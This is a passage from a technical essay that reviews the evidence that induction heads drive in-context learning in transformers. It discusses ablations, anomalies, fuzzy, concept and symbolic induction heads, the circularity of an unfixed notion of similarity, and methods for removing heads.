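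For instance, suppose the list has only two tokens, "leys" and "Potter", from the *Harry Potter* passage. During the phase change, the loss on "leys" falls by 2 nats and the loss on "Potter" rises by 1. If removing a head raises the loss on "leys" by 1 and lowers the loss on "Potter" by 0.5, its score is (−2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5) ÷ √5, or about −1.1. The head was improving the prediction of the repeated name and worsening the prediction of the new one, as expected of an induction head.

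In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Olsson and colleagues consider the evidence only suggestive in the small models with MLPs. Removing a head can disrupt MLP neurons that had merely adapted to its presence, making the head look more important than it is. An MLP may also normally use two heads but work with either one, so removing them one at a time makes both look unimportant.

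The plots divide heads into "previous token", "induction" and "other", but the researchers do not state the cut-off for each label. This matters less because they removed each head, so anyone can rank the heads by the effect of removal and then classify them by another method. In small attention-only models, that method could be weight analysis. In the small models from their 2021 paper, every induction head used the output of a previous-token head and had the eigenvalues expected of a head that copies. The ablation argument therefore holds in those models without behavioural scores. In models with MLPs, the ranking would still hold, but the label "induction head" would have weaker support.

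Later ablation studies often choose heads by a fixed rule and compare them with random ones. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) and *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) both do this. The first removes the 2% of heads in each layer that copy most.

No comparable data exist for the full-scale models, because ablating every head would have taken too much compute. Larger models have more heads to remove, and each test run takes more compute. The researchers estimate that the total compute grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a full set of ablations for the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 10,000 times as much as for the 13-million-parameter one. Citations can omit this limit. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) summarises the 2022 paper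 as showing that removing induction heads "wipes out most in-context learning", without saying that this was in small models.

### Examples of abstract behaviour

The fourth argument rests entirely on behavioural evidence. Olsson and colleagues used the prefix-matching and copying scores to classify the example heads in their 13-billion-parameter model as induction heads. They identified the heads' more abstract abilities, such as translation, from attention patterns and effects on the logits.

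The examples show that one head can both copy literally and match more abstractly, but not how many induction heads do so or how much in-context learning these abilities account for. Olsson and colleagues grade the argument as establishing only "plausibility".

### What the weights show

The fifth argument has two forms, and the simpler one starts from behaviour. An induction head looks for an earlier case that resembles the present one and predicts the same outcome. This is a nearest-neighbour method, and such methods improve with more data. A longer context contains more earlier cases, so an induction head should help more at the 500th token than at the 50th. This is a good reason to expect induction heads to contribute something in any model that has them, but it doesn't measure how much they contribute.

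The other form uses the model's weights instead of observations of its behaviour. Elhage and colleagues had worked out from the parameters of a two-layer model what its induction head would do, so they could tell that the head would contribute to in-context learning without running it. Olsson and colleagues add an argument by elimination. In a two-layer attention-only model, the only other plausible source of in-context learning is a basic copying head, which repeats earlier tokens without matching what came before them. One-layer models also have such heads, but their in-context learning shows no large jump. Induction heads are therefore the most likely main source in the two-layer model.

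The elimination works only if the list of candidates is complete. Olsson and colleagues grade the argument as weak evidence that induction heads provide the *majority* of in-context learning, even in small attention-only models. They grade it as strong evidence for *some* contribution in small models, both with and without MLPs. The strong grade is puzzling for models with MLPs, because they also say they can't reverse-engineer induction heads there. For those models, the grade must depend on the simpler, behavioural form.

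The step from literal copying to abstract matching is a conjecture. Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads in large models match on more than the previous token, and that they compare and copy abstract features of language rather than exact tokens. The circuit could plausibly do this because it compares vectors, and a large model may give similar vectors to words with similar meanings. Redwood Research reported a small sign of this in two-layer models, where the output side of the induction heads also did some fuzzy matching between tokens with similar meanings. But nobody had traced an abstract match through the weights of a large model.

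### From small models to large ones

The last argument extends the others to large models. All the models with more than one layer go through a phase change, gain about the same amount of in-context learning, follow similar paths in plots of their losses and form behavioural induction heads. If large models use a different mechanism, Olsson and colleagues ask, where does the switch from one mechanism to the other happen, and "why is there no visible sign" of it?

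If large models learn in context by a different mechanism from small ones, the measurements on large models were unlikely to reveal it. The evidence for full-scale models consists of losses and behavioural head scores, and two different mechanisms could produce the same values of both. The ablations and weight-based plots, which might have revealed a difference, cover only small models.

The paper's appendix also shows that induction heads form at different depths in different models. In the small attention-only models, they form in the last layer. In the five- and six-layer models with MLPs, they form more in the second-to-last layer, and in the 24- and 40-layer models, most form in the first half. A head in the last layer of an attention-only model acts directly on the prediction, while the output of a head in the first half of a deep model passes through many further layers that can transform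 it. The heads in the large models therefore probably play a less direct part in the prediction. This doesn't prove that the large models use a different mechanism, since the two-head circuit needs only two layers and could form early in a deep model.

In a comment published with the paper, Tom Lieberum reports that he applied the behavioural test to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, an open model family, and found likely induction heads, mostly from the middle layers onwards. His result extends the behavioural evidence to models from outside Anthropic, but doesn't show how the heads work. Barez and colleagues write that induction becomes more complex in larger models while "the core principle remains the same", but their detailed account of the circuit comes from a two-layer model.

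The table shows how much each argument depends on behavioural scores. The last column gives the paper's own grade for the claim that induction heads provide most in-context learning in large models.

| Argument | How the researchers identified heads | What remains without behavioural scores | Grade for large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | Prefix matching, plus weights in small models | The jump in all models with two or more layers; its link to induction heads in small attention-only models | Medium, correlational |
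| Smeared keys | No identification needed | The whole result, which concerns access to the previous token | Weak, interventional |
| Ablation | Labels with no stated cut-off | A ranking of heads by effect, which weights can label in small attention-only models | None |
| Abstract examples | Prefix matching and copying | Nothing | Plausibility |
| Weight analysis | Weights | The account of small attention-only models | None |
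| Continuity | Prefix matching | Similar losses in small and large models | Analogy |

Only the smeared-key experiment and the weight analysis can work without any behavioural scores, and neither included a large model. For large models, every argument that identifies particular heads as induction heads relies on their behaviour.

### Results that did not fit

Olsson and colleagues list several results that they could not explain. Some of them could have counted against the claim.

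The most serious challenge to the claim comes from the six-layer attention-only model, which is in the group of models where the evidence for the claim is strongest. In the second half of training, this model develops a head that is not an induction head, yet removing it has an effect similar to reversing the phase change. If other kinds of head can do this, the phase change is not a unique signature of induction heads. The effect appears in the score based on all 10,000 tokens, so it doesn't show that the head also contributes much to the token-loss difference. A single head in a single model could not refute a claim about the majority of in-context learning, but several such heads with a large effect on the token-loss difference could. The definition of an induction head would have to be fixed first, because otherwise a defender of the claim could call these heads more abstract induction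 heads that the random-token test had missed.

In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one of the induction heads has the opposite effect on in-context learning from removing the others. This is evidence that a head can pass the behavioural test without contributing positively to in-context learning. But the 2022 claim is about induction heads as a group, so one exception doesn't refute it. The ablation results for the four-layer model with MLPs have much less pronounced peaks than those of any other model. If this means that many heads each contribute slightly to in-context learning in that model, it weakens the case that a few induction heads provide most of it.

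Some heads in the deepest models match prefixes but suppress copying. The 2022 definition of an induction head requires copying, so it excludes these heads and they can't count against the claim. Later papers often drop that requirement. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons*, for example, argues that a high prefix-matching score alone "robustly flags" induction heads. On that definition, these heads count as induction heads even though they make the expected token less likely, which is evidence against a simple version of the claim.

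Another anomaly is that, in the small attention-only models, removing a head that is not an induction head usually appears to increase in-context learning, measured as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of language or from the context, so the context can contribute more when damage weakens that general knowledge. Suppose that a model's loss is 2.9 nats at the 50th token and 2.5 at the 500th, and that removing a head raises these to 3.2 and 2.6. The model is now worse at both positions, but the difference has grown from 0.4 to 0.6. A change in the measure is therefore not necessarily a change in the model's ability to learn from context, although this does not count directly against induction heads.

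The other anomaly is that the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens barely varies with model size. The researchers checked whether this was an artefact of those positions by comparing various earlier tokens with the last token of an 8,192-token context, and still found only slight differences between models. Around the 100th token, small models improved very slightly faster than large ones. The researchers call the result "strange" but not "shocking", since large models start from a lower loss and may be learning harder things from the rest of the context.

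The measure's constancy across model sizes fits the claim, because small and large models both form induction heads. But the measure misses much of the improvement in few-shot accuracy that comes with size, which limits what the claim can explain. Large models' advantage in the first ten tokens is also hard to attribute to induction heads, because ten tokens of ordinary text rarely contain a pattern to repeat. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this advantage comes partly from greater knowledge of the world.

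Olsson and colleagues also discuss two outside results that seem to conflict with their hypothesis. O'Connor and Andreas found that removing every word except the nouns from the context can improve a model's predictions, although this breaks up the sequences that an induction head would match. Xie and colleagues found that LSTMs, an older kind of neural network without attention heads, outperformed transformers on an artificial in-context learning task. Olsson and colleagues reply that removing words helped only models retrained on the altered text, and they suspect that the artificial task suited LSTMs unusually well. Both replies are reasonable, and they restrict the claim to transformers trained on natural text.

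### The rival explanation

Olsson and colleagues themselves offer a rival explanation. The phase change may be the point at which a model learns to combine heads in different layers, so that one head can use what another has written. Induction heads are one product of this ability, but there could be many other kinds of "composition heads". They would all form at the same time, and induction heads would be the kind that researchers already knew how to recognise. In large models, which have room for many more kinds, the others might together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do.

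This explanation accounts for the co-occurrence as well as the original claim does. It predicts that in-context learning and induction heads will appear together, and that one-layer models will have neither. Barez and colleagues later reported that heads that follow the syntax of a sentence can also specialise in the same window as induction heads, which makes this explanation more plausible.

The smeared-key experiment counts against the rival explanation in very small models, because a one-layer model with smeared keys develops in-context learning even though it can't combine heads from different layers. The ablations also favour induction heads in the small attention-only models. But Olsson and colleagues propose the rival explanation mainly for models above some size, and they ran neither experiment on models that large. To separate the two explanations in a larger model, researchers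 can remove its induction heads after training or discourage copying during training, as *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) did with a method called HAPAX.

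## Literal, fuzzy and task-level induction

According to the 2022 hypothesis, induction heads do more than repeat text word for word, so the meaning of the hypothesis depends on what else counts as induction. Literal induction completes [A][B] … [A] with [B], where the repeated tokens are identical. Fuzzy induction, the version in the hypothesis, needs only similar tokens. Task-level induction means inferring a task from examples and performing it on a new item.

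### One list of words, three predictions

Suppose a model reads "hot cold large small wet dry", then one more word, and has to predict the next. The list consists of pairs of opposites, and each word is one token. The three kinds of induction make these predictions:

| Last word | Literal | Fuzzy | Task-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | cold | cold | cold |
| big | None | small | small |
| early | None | No close match | late |
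| cold | large | large | hot |

The word "big" is new to the list, but it resembles "large", which came before "small", so fuzzy induction predicts "small". "Early" doesn't closely resemble any earlier word, so a model can continue with "late" only if it has picked up the pattern of opposites. After "cold", literal and fuzzy induction both predict "large", because "large" followed "cold" the first time, but the pattern of opposites predicts "hot". A head that raises the logit of "large" here works against a head that raises the logit of "hot", yet both are induction heads under a broad enough definition.

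The border between fuzzy and task-level induction is hard to draw, but the fuzzy formula, [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], leaves out the relation between A and B that task-level induction depends on. If A\* is "hot", B\* is "cold" and A is "early", the right answer is "late". "Early" arguably resembles "hot", because both are adjectives with an opposite, and "late" resembles "cold" for the same reason, so the formula can seem to fit. But "dry" and "small" resemble "cold" just as much, and only the relation between "early" and "late" singles out the right answer.

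### The example heads of 2022

To show that induction heads do more than copy, Olsson and colleagues presented three heads from their largest model, which has 40 layers:

| Head | Layer | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 8 or 26 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The first head repeats names and phrases from the opening of *Harry Potter*. Olsson and colleagues tested the second on one sentence about a temple, in English, then French, then German. As the model reads the later versions, the head attends to the earlier word whose meaning should come next, even where the languages order their words differently. The head doesn't always raise the logit of the correct translation directly, though they found that it helps on the whole. They guess that later layers process its output further.

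For the third head, they invented a task. Each line of the prompt pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a colon and a number:

- month and animal: 0
- month and fruit: 1
- colour and animal: 2
- colour and fruit: 3

To predict the number, a head can attend from the colon to an earlier line of the same type and copy its number. On a range of similar problems, this head gave about 65% of its attention from the colons to the correct positions. If the four types are equally common, a head that attended only to earlier numbers, regardless of the words, would average about 25%. A head that also used whether the second word was an animal or a fruit, but not the first word, would average about 50%. The head therefore probably used both words, at least some of the time.

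Literal induction can fail on this task. In the researchers' sample prompt, the last line begins "yellow lion:" and the correct number is 2. "Lion" appears in four earlier lines, always after a month, so the number after it is 0 each time. A head that matched "lion" and the colon literally would predict 0.

The pattern-matching head uses fuzzy matching but still copies literally, because the correct number is already in the prompt. In translation, the word to predict also differs from the word the head attends to, so both the matching and the copying are fuzzy.

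Olsson and colleagues place the pattern-matching head in layer 8 in their table of scores but in layer 26 in their description of the task. This may be a slip. But if the table and the description refer to different heads, the example is not evidence that the head with scores of 0.69 and 0.94 also did the task.

The researchers write that the comparison is "not a metaphor or a blurring of the definition". Their main argument is that the same heads that translate or match patterns also pass the test on random tokens. They suggest two explanations for how one head can do both. It may run a general procedure of which copying is a special case, just as translating English into English is copying. Or it may copy literally when it works on plain tokens and match more abstractly when it works on the output of earlier layers.

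The translation head is the weakest support for this defence. Olsson and colleagues describe the example heads as scoring highly on both tests, but this head's copying score of 0.20 is not high on a scale from −1 to 1. A head that raised the logits of all 25 tokens in the test equally would score about −0.85, so the translation head still clearly favours the token it attends to. That is enough to meet the definition, which sets no minimum score. The test also ignores later layers, so it may understate what a head in layer 7 contributes.

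A more serious weakness is that the two scores come from different texts. Only the prefix-matching test repeats its random tokens, so the copying score measures whether a head raises the logit of whatever token it attends to when there is nothing to match. A head could score well on both tests even though neither measures whether it copies the token after a match.

Even if all three heads pass, the defence shows only that a head that copies literally can also translate. It gives no reason to call a head an induction head just because it translates. Olsson and colleagues required a head to pass the literal test before calling it an induction head, but several later papers dropped that requirement.

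### Wider matching of identical tokens

Some later varieties match longer sequences but still compare identical tokens. The 2022 definition already allowed for this, since it lets a head match on the "current and/or recent tokens", and Olsson and colleagues often saw heads that matched several tokens loosely. Akyürek and colleagues (2024) then identified n-gram heads (an n-gram is a sequence of n tokens), which respond to sequences longer than two tokens, as Yang, Campbell and colleagues note in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). A head that completes [A][B][C] … [A][B] with [C] by matching both [A] and [B] is more demanding than an ordinary induction head, which needs only one matching token.

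Edelman and colleagues (2024) studied "statistical induction heads", which count how often each token has followed the current one. If B followed A three times and C followed it once, the head favours B over C by three to one. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* that such exact counting is only a limiting case of what the circuit can do. When a head matches several tokens, exact matches are rare, and counting them gives zero probability to any token that has not yet followed the full sequence.

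They showed that a two-layer transformer can also use partial matches. First-layer heads copy the last few tokens into each position. A second-layer head then compares the most recent tokens with every earlier stretch of the same length, and gives each stretch a weight that grows exponentially with the number of positions at which the tokens agree. In a simplified form, where every position counts equally:

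weight = exp(β × number of matching positions)

Here β is a number set by the model's weights. Suppose that the last two tokens are A B. Earlier in the text, C followed A B once, D followed a different token and then B three times, and E followed pairs that matched at neither position four times. The predictions are:

| β | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 67.6% | 27.4% | 5.0% |
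| 5 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Only the exact match counts when β is large, but partial matches count too when it is moderate. When β is zero, the head ignores the preceding tokens and counts how often each token has appeared, which is no longer induction in any useful sense. A start-of-sequence token lets the model give a small probability to tokens that have never followed a match, because the head can attend to it as if it were one more piece of evidence. Transformers trained on artificial random sequences developed the predicted attention patterns.

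Soft matching is fuzzy, but it is clear whether two tokens match, and the head still predicts tokens that appeared in the text.

Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, tested how heads use the surrounding text. They gave the model Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times, with the words of the third repetition scrambled. Two heads in layer 15 almost stopped attending to the scrambled copy. In a harder test, they presented three scrambled versions of the phrase three times each in random order, so a word's correct successor depended on which version it appeared in. One head at first spread its attention over all the versions, but after the third phrase it attended mainly to successors from the matching one.

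Such heads still match identical tokens but use the surrounding text to choose among the matches. Saanum and Schulz measured only attention, so their results don't show whether the heads raise the logits of the tokens they select.

### From copying tokens to copying meanings

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, dropped the requirement that a head copy the token it attends to. Their semantic induction heads attend to one word, such as "pen", and raise the logit of a related word, such as "writing". They looked for three grammatical relations, such as verb and object, and seven semantic relations, such as part and whole, in InternLM2-1.8B, a 24-layer model.

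To score each head, the researchers first selected cases in which it gave the first word of a related pair more than 2.2 times as much attention as any other token. They then calculated how much of the head's boost to earlier tokens went to the second word. For the relations between verbs and their subjects or objects, the best heads scored close to 0.3. When the researchers replaced the second word with an arbitrary token, the scores stayed below 0.1.

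The test requires both words to have appeared already, so the head promotes a word from the context, but the test has no counterpart to prefix matching. The current token doesn't have to resemble any earlier token, and nothing earlier in the text has to repeat. A head could pass because the model's weights already associate pens with writing. Ren and colleagues found that some of these heads develop at around the same time as the ability to follow a pattern in examples, but this is a correlation, and they did not remove the heads to test whether the ability depends on them.

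A head can't translate the French "pommes de terre" into the English "potatoes" by pairing up tokens, because the two consist of different numbers of tokens. Starting from this problem, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models have concept induction heads, which copy whole words or names, alongside the familiar heads that copy single tokens.

The idea comes from research on reading. Psychologists distinguish a route that converts letters into sounds from one that goes directly to a word's meaning. Damage to the first can produce deep dyslexia, in which people understand words without being able to read them letter by letter. One patient read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school".

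To find heads that copy whole words, Feucht and colleagues used the following procedure, here with the bird name "waxwing", which the model reads as "w", "ax", "wing":

1. Write a sequence of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then repeat the random tokens and add only "w".
2. Make a corrupted prompt by replacing everything in the first half with other random tokens, so that the model has nothing to copy.
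3. Take one head's output from the first prompt, at the position just before the final "w", and insert it at the same position in the corrupted prompt.
4. Measure how much this raises the probability of "ax" after "w".

The inserted output comes from a position before "w" but has to help predict the token after "w", so a head that does this is probably carrying the whole word. For comparison, the researchers also scored heads for copying single tokens, using random tokens and measuring the effect on the next one. They ran both tests on four models with roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3, OLMo-2 and Pythia.

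The two scores were uncorrelated in Llama-3 and negatively correlated in the other three models. The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When a model is about to repeat "windowpane", which consists of "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attend to "window" and concept heads to "ane". The largest effects were at least three times smaller when the researchers used random tokens, which suggests that concept heads don't simply copy several tokens at once regardless of what they are.

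They then removed the highest-scoring heads of each kind, replacing their outputs with an average taken over ordinary documents. The prompts listed ten words, then their counterparts up to the tenth, which the model had to supply. In Llama-2, the effects were:

| Task | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Translations, synonyms, opposites | Accuracy falls | Little change |
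| Copying random tokens | Little change | Copying fails |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

The models can still copy English words after either ablation because they can copy them as tokens or as meanings. When researchers removed 32 token heads and asked the models to repeat text, they began to paraphrase it. Llama-2 turned "in many cases have caught myself" into "I have caught myself many times". Llama-3 rewrote a short Python loop as different code that gave the same result.

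This is good evidence for two separate routes in Llama-2, and results from the other models are mostly similar. Pythia is the main exception, since removing its token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and opposites. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation, but they note that Pythia was trained on far less text than the other models, so the two kinds of head may not have fully separated. In OLMo-2, removing concept heads also harmed the copying of random tokens. The separation was also weaker in Llama-2 when each word was a single token.

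The researchers also tested what information the concept heads carry by taking their outputs while Llama-2 translated a word from Spanish into Italian, and inserting them while it translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then produced the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. The effect was strongest with the top 80 heads. The concept heads' output therefore seems to represent a meaning that the model can express in several languages.

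The test that selects concept heads still uses verbatim repetition, since "waxwing" appears in the same form both times. But it doesn't require the heads to copy random tokens, and most of the top concept heads score poorly at that. The 2022 translation head, with its prefix-matching score of 0.85, therefore looks more like an exception than a typical case. Olsson and colleagues argued that the same heads do both literal and abstract copying, but Feucht and colleagues found that mostly different heads do each. They also found a few heads in each model that do both, and some concept heads in OLMo-2 that were token heads earlier in training.

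What these results imply for the 2022 claim depends on which heads are called induction heads. If only token heads count, the ablations show that Llama-2 can translate without many of its strongest induction heads, but if concept heads count too, the same ablations show that it needs induction heads to translate.

### Induction over abstract roles

Yang and colleagues openly widened the term furthest. They use "induction" for any prediction of the next token from the transitions seen in the context, and they apply it to sequences of abstract roles. In their task, the third word of each three-word group repeats either the first word (the ABA rule) or the second (the ABB rule). If a prompt contains "dog cup dog", "tree pen tree" and "sun key", the answer is "sun". Llama-3 70B answered 95% of such prompts correctly when the words were random.

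Literal induction can't solve this task, because neither "sun" nor "key" has appeared before. Yang and colleagues found evidence that the model solves it in three stages:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads mark the third word of each complete group as playing role A, because it matches the first word.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads attend from the end of the prompt to these third words and predict that role A comes next.
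3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word that plays role A in the unfinished group, which is "sun", and raise its logit.

To separate roles from words, the researchers built pairs of prompts in which the third words were identical but played role A in one prompt and role B in the other. Inserting a symbolic induction head's output from one prompt into the other pushed the model towards the answer for the opposite rule. Removing the highest-scoring heads of any of the three types soon reduced the probability of the correct answer to almost zero. Removing the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers had a similar effect only when nearly all of them were gone. The outputs also carried some information about the particular words, so the roles were not perfectly abstract.

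A symbolic induction head predicts a role, which other heads turn into a word. It does not match identical tokens or copy one. Yang and colleagues found that these heads were not simply the induction heads of 2022. Across all heads, the symbolic score had a correlation of only 0.13 with the prefix-matching score, but 0.82 with the score for function vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples illustrate. They conclude that symbolic induction heads and function vector heads are essentially the same heads. "Induction" here describes an interpretation of what the heads compute and no longer identifies the heads that the 2022 test would find.

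A follow-up study gives another reason to distinguish the task from the head. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on a version of the task with one complete group. The models developed symbol abstraction heads but no symbolic induction heads. Instead, they applied the rule by transforming the representation at the final position, layer by layer, until it pointed to the right word.

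Li and Webb also trained networks without attention. To measure how well each network represented the rule, they shifted its internal activations from the average for ABA towards the average for ABB, or the reverse, and counted how often its answer switched to the one the other rule gives. The answer switched every time in all five attention-free networks, just as in the standard transformer. How these networks carry out the task is still unknown, and large language models may do it differently. But a network without attention heads can't contain an induction head, so success at task-level induction is not in itself evidence of one.

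Researchers are still applying the name more widely. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes "deduction heads" as a specialised variant of induction heads. They help a model navigate a tree-shaped diagram by moving information up one level per layer.

The varieties differ in what they keep of the literal rule:

| Variety | What it adds | Must the matched tokens be identical? | Must the head copy the token it attends to? |
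|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram and statistical | Longer matches, counts of successors | Yes | Yes |
| Context-sensitive | A choice among several successors | Yes | Not measured |
| Soft matching | Partial matches | Yes, but only at some positions | Yes |
| Semantic | A relation between two words | No match needed | No |
| Concept | Whole words and their meanings | Only in the selection test | No, it can pass on a meaning |
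| Symbolic | Abstract roles | No | No, it predicts a role |

### How similarity can make every head an induction head

Olsson and colleagues' formula for fuzzy induction requires tokens to be similar "in some space", but they do not specify the space. If any space is allowed, the formula fits every attention head. This argument is not from the papers discussed so far, but it relies only on the standard equation for attention.

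Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the attention that position i pays to position j is:

a(i, j) = exp(q(i) · k(j)) ÷ Σ exp(q(i) · k(l)), summed over l from 1 to i

Here q(i) is the query at position i and k(j) is the key at position j. A fuzzy induction head should attend from i to j when the token before j resembles the token at i. Now suppose that the head's own score may serve as the measure of resemblance:

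similarity of token i and token j − 1 = q(i) · k(j)

Under this definition, any head attends most to the position after the most "similar" token, because the two sides of the equation are the same number, so no observation of the head's attention could show otherwise.

Take a head that always attends to the previous position, whatever the words are. It reads "the red dog chased cats". At "cats", its score is 4 for the position before and 0 for all the others:

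| Attended word | Score | Attention | Word before it | "Similarity" of that word to "cats" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 1.7% | None | None |
| red | 0 | 1.7% | the | 0 |
| dog | 0 | 1.7% | red | 0 |
| chased | 4 | 93.2% | dog | 4 |
| cats | 0 | 1.7% | chased | 0 |

The head has no information about meaning, although at "cats" it attends to the word after "dog", which seems to reflect the similarity between cats and dogs. One position earlier, at "chased", it attends to "dog", which follows "red". By the same measure, "chased" is as similar to "red" as "cats" is to "dog".

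The other half of the formula is just as easy to satisfy. If attending to "chased" makes this head raise the logit of "banana", one can define the similarity of "chased" and "banana" as the size of the increase. The head then counts as copying a word similar to the one it attended to. Every head attends to some token, and nearly every head raises some logits relative to others, so nearly every head qualifies as a fuzzy induction head.

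No researcher has proposed such a measure, and it is absurd when written out, but a milder version of the same circular reasoning is an easier mistake to make. Suppose a head attends to an unexpected word, and a researcher explains this by saying that the model must represent the two contexts as similar. If the head's attention is the only evidence for that representation, the explanation is circular.

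The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point more generally in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972). He argued that we learn very little from being told that two things are similar until we know in what respect. For example, which bags at an airport are most alike depends on who is sorting them and why, since a passenger cares about their owner and destination, while a pilot cares about their weight.

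Counting shared properties doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose only three things exist, a, b and c, and belonging to any group of them counts as a property. Then a and b share two properties, because they both belong to the groups {a, b} and {a, b, c}. The other two pairs also share two properties each. With n things, every pair shares exactly 2^(n − 2) properties, so no pair is more alike than any other. Similarity is informative only when something limits which properties count.

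Each attention head's query and key weights define their own measure of similarity between tokens, so a researcher who accepts whatever measure a head uses has not limited what counts as similar.

### What restores content

One remedy is to fix the measure of similarity before examining the head. The task with months and animals does this, because the four types of line are part of the task. The head could have given only 25% of its attention to the right positions, so the 65% figure is informative. Feucht and colleagues' translation test likewise uses existing word lists to decide which answers are correct, and soft matching counts identical tokens. In the invented example, an independent measure of meaning would presumably rate "cats" and "dog" as close and "chased" and "red" as unrelated. The head gives over 90% of its attention to the previous word in both cases, so its attention doesn't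 follow meaning.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* applied a fixed measure of similarity during training. Its HAPAX method gives a model no credit for predicting tokens that it could copy from an earlier repetition. A stricter version also excludes tokens very similar to ones the model could copy, such as "National" with and without a space in front, which raised the excluded share of the training text from 31.7% to 52.5%. The researchers treat the stricter version as a stress test because it also removes useful material unrelated to copying. A fixed measure makes a claim testable, but it may be the wrong one, since a head might match contexts by a genuine similarity that the measure misses.

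Another remedy is to require a particular mechanism, in which the head uses information about the token before each candidate position to choose where to attend. The head in the example fails this requirement because it chooses by distance alone. If "sofa" replaces "dog", it still attends from "cats" to "chased". Replacing words in this way is possible even in models whose weights are too complicated to analyse. But it shows only that a head uses the preceding token, not that it uses that token's similarity to the current one, so the test still needs an independent measure of similarity.

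A stricter rule could require the original two-head circuit, but that would exclude heads that copy perfectly by another mechanism and would be much harder to check in a large model.

The third remedy, which Olsson and colleagues used to select their heads, is to require literal copying. Any reasonable measure should rate a token at least as similar to itself as to any other token, so a head that matches similar tokens should also match identical ones. On repeated random tokens, the head that always attends to the previous position would have a prefix-matching score near zero. The test has to include copying as well as attention, because in the HAPAX model, six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores made the token they should have copied less likely.

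Requiring literal copying limits which heads count as induction heads, but not which of their other behaviours count as fuzzy induction, so those behaviours still need a fixed measure. The requirement also makes a broad version of the 2022 claim harder to defend. Most symbolic induction heads and most of the top concept heads in Llama-2 would probably fail it, so their contribution to in-context learning could no longer count as evidence for the claim.

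## Whether trained models need induction heads

The 2022 claim is easiest to test in a narrow form, where only heads that match identical tokens count as induction heads and "drive" means a trained model can't learn from its context without them. If researchers remove those heads and the model learns from its context just as well, the claim is false for that model.

A trained model can need induction heads to varying degrees, so a test should measure how much in-context learning it loses without them. Olsson and colleagues hypothesize that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning. If they are right, removing all the induction heads should destroy more than half of it, and removing the same number of other heads should do much less harm. They ran ablations only on small models, but several groups have since run them on larger ones.

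### How to remove a head

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a set of texts. Zero ablation can make a head look more important than it is, because much of the head's output may be the same for every text. Suppose a head writes 6 along some direction when the context contains a repetition and 4 when it doesn't, and later layers have adapted to the average of 5. On a text with a repetition, zero ablation removes all 6, although 5 of that carries no information about the text. Mean ablation removes only 1, the part that depends on the repetition.

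Bajaj and colleagues instead intervened on attention, either blocking a head's attention altogether or making the head attend equally to every position. Both interventions made models less likely to continue a repeated sequence, but equal attention had the weaker effect, perhaps because the head still copies a blend of information from every position.

Removing any large group of heads can damage a model, so researchers also remove random heads for comparison. These should come from the same layers as the induction heads. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) found that the heads that matter most for language tasks cluster in the middle layers of the 66-billion-parameter model OPT-66B. If a researcher removes induction heads from the middle layers and random heads from everywhere, the choice of layers alone could explain a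 difference in damage.

The comparison is also informative only while the model still works without the random heads. Bajaj and colleagues had models repeat lists of 14 letters and measured how often a model followed one letter with the next letter in the list. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this fell from 0.98 to 0.28 without its 50 strongest induction heads, but only to 0.90 without 50 random heads. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.00 without the induction heads and 1.00 without the random heads. But when they removed 100 heads from Qwen, it scored 0.25 without the induction heads and 0.00 without the random heads. These results show that literal copying depends on induction heads in these two models, as expected from the definition of induction heads.

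### Heads that cover for each other

A head can also matter more than removing it suggests. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only model on short sequences in which it saw two images with arbitrary labels and then had to give the label of one of them. Many of the eight heads in the second layer became strong induction heads, and the model was right 99.99% of the time.

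Removing the strongest head left accuracy at around 98%, and removing any other head had almost no effect. Singh and colleagues also switched off every head in the second layer except one. The strongest head reached around 98% by itself, and some of the others also did well alone. The heads were redundant, so removing them one at a time could make them all seem unimportant. The previous-token heads in the first layer were redundant too, since each of three could support at least one of the strongest induction heads.

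A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that two heads each raise the logit of the right label by 4 relative to the wrong one:

| Heads working | Logit advantage | Probability of the right label |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 8 | 99.97% |
| One | 4 | 98.2% |
| Neither | 0 | 50% |

The model needs at least one of the two heads, but either will do. The 2022 claim is about induction heads as a group, so a fair test has to remove the whole group. However, a larger group is more likely to include heads that matter for some other reason.

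### Removing induction heads from large models

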